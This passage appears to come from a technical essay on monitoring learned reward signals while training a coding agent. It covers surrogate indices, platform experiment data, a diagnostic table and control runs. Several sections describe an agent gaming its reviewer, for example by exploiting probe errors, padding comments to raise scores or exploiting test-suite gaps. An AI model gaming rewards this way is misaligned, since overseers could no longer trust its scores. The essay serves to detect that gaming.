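The sample should include attempts that the reviewer is confident about. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) explains why for companies that use automatic scores to decide which product changes to launch. If a company runs real experiments only on uncertain cases, it cannot see when high scores stop predicting good results. The remedy is to also run real experiments on a random share of the high-scoring changes.

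Repeated testing also produces false alarms. With ten comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40%. Using a 0.5% level for each comparison keeps the overall chance below 5%, but raises the required sample from 1,530 to about 2,600 attempts.

The company should set its stopping rules before training starts, using both measurements. If overall success falls clearly below that of an earlier checkpoint, the company should stop training and return to that checkpoint. If overall success is still rising but success at equal scores has fallen too far, the company can keep the agent but should stop rewarding it with the current reviewer's score. In the invented example, the company might have discarded an agent that was still improving if it had based its rule only on success at equal scores.

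Choosing the best checkpoint introduces another error. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each gets 1,530 test attempts, the highest measured success rate will overstate the true rate by about 2 percentage points on average. A final test of the chosen checkpoint on new bugs corrects this.

### Results that arrive after training ends

Some results arrive too late to help the company decide whether to stop a training run. It may want to know whether a fix works for a year without causing new faults, but training may last only a few weeks. The company could use old fixes to build a surrogate index that predicts the one-year result from the test results, the maintainers' decision and whether anyone reopened the bug within 30 days. It could then apply the index to new fixes.

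Comparability is the assumption most likely to fail. If the old fixes came from people or weaker agents, the new agent may pass the same early checks with code that causes different problems later. Hidden causes are another risk, since a badly organised program may both confuse the reviewer and produce more faults later. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to some cases with hidden causes.

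The company should save its checkpoints and record which one produced each fix, along with the score at the time. When the late results arrive, it can repeat the comparison at equal scores, return to an earlier checkpoint if necessary and correct the index before the next run. It should compare fixes of the same age, since last month's fixes have had less time to fail than last year's.

### What online companies have found

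Online companies have more experience than AI developers in checking early measures against later results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts agreed that a change's short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs.

There are exceptions, especially when a change affects the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more content and were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it ranked "trashy" videos lower. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was above the comparison group's after three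 months.

The most detailed figures come from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data to predict the 63-day results of 200 experiments. The predicted and actual results agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time. However, about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right that often. Of the changes that the 14-day index would have launched, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days. The index identified 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit at 63 days.

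These results are encouraging, but Netflix's early measure was just its late measure taken over a shorter period. A learned score is a different kind of measure, and training directly optimises the policy to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues describe how a team might find that people who return after 7 days are also likely to return after 60, and then send everyone a notification every 7 days. The early measure would rise, but it would no longer predict the late one as it did before.

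Schultzberg tested a learned score on 183 experiments from Upworthy, a news site that had shown readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and Schultzberg compared the change in rating with the change in clicks. After correction for measurement noise, changes in rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks. A new headline would have to be rated 134 points higher than the old one to give 90% confidence that it would increase clicks. That is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every headline would still need a real experiment.

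Noise would have reduced the measured relationship by only about a third, so it was not the main problem. The ratings measured informativeness rather than the ability to attract clicks, and Schultzberg notes that a rating aimed at clicks might do better. The result shows that a precise score can still be almost useless for predicting a particular outcome.

Schultzberg also proves that a score can satisfy Prentice's criterion within every experiment without predicting which changes will work. Suppose higher scores go with more success in one experiment and less in another. The score may account for the whole effect of the change in each, but the company could not use a higher score in a third experiment to predict whether success would rise or fall. Comparing checkpoints within one run therefore does not show whether the coding company can use the reviewer's scores to choose between training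 methods. The company would need results from many comparable runs. Mixing different kinds of run can create a misleading correlation. Schultzberg constructs two groups that each have no relationship between score and result but have a squared correlation of 0.81 when combined.

### Combining the two tests

Fresh labels show whether a concept still has the same meaning, and success at equal scores shows whether it still predicts the return. The two tests can disagree, so there are four cases:

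| Concept stable? | Return still predicted? | Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The signal works on the outputs tested so far. | Continue, and keep testing a random sample. |
| Yes | No | The agent produces the concept, but it no longer goes with success. | Lower the signal's weight or remove it, and rely more on real results. Retraining the probe on the same concept will not help. |
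| No | Yes | The score predicts success for a reason other than the intended concept. | Treat it only as a predictor of success, test it more often, and find out what it now measures. |
| No | No | The agent has probably learned to exploit the probe's errors, or its outputs have moved beyond what the probe can judge. | Return to the last checkpoint that passed both tests, then retrain the probe on newly labelled outputs. |

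CAST belongs in the second row because the drugs actually suppressed premature beats. The coding agent would also belong there if it learned to explain every bug correctly but still wrote faulty fixes. Better labels for the explanations would not then make the fixes correct.

The third row is easy to overlook because training appears to be going well. Suppose the probe has begun to respond to long comments, and the agent tends to write long comments when it has found the fault. The score still predicts success, but the agent could easily learn to write long comments every time. The company would also be wrong to tell customers that the score measures explanations.

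### A control run

These comparisons are between a policy and earlier versions of itself, so they cannot show how it would have developed without the learned signal. To find out, the company needs a control run with the same starting agent, bugs and computing budget, but rewarded only for passing the tests. If both runs stop improving at the same level, the agent may have reached the limit of its ability. If only the run with the reviewer stops improving, the reviewer is a more likely cause.

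The control run can also help explain a fall in success among attempts with the same score. The reviewer scores the control agent's attempts, but the scores don't affect its training. Suppose success among high-scoring attempts falls from 80% to 45% in the main run and from 80% to 70% in the control run. About 10 points of the main run's 35-point fall then probably come from the reviewer scoring unfamiliar kinds of attempt. If both agents have changed by about the same amount, the other 25 points most likely come from training on the reviewer's score.

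One control run may not be enough, because two runs with the same reward can end at different levels by chance. The company should repeat both kinds of run with several random seeds if it can afford to. It should also judge the agents by a measure neither trained on, such as hidden tests or a maintainer's review, since the control agent may have learned to exploit gaps in the test suite.

If the control agent never gets past the cold start, the comparison shows only that the reviewer helped the main agent get past it. A second control run could start from the main agent's first checkpoint that passes some tests and train on test results alone. If this run overtakes the main run, the company should have switched off the reviewer's reward at that checkpoint.
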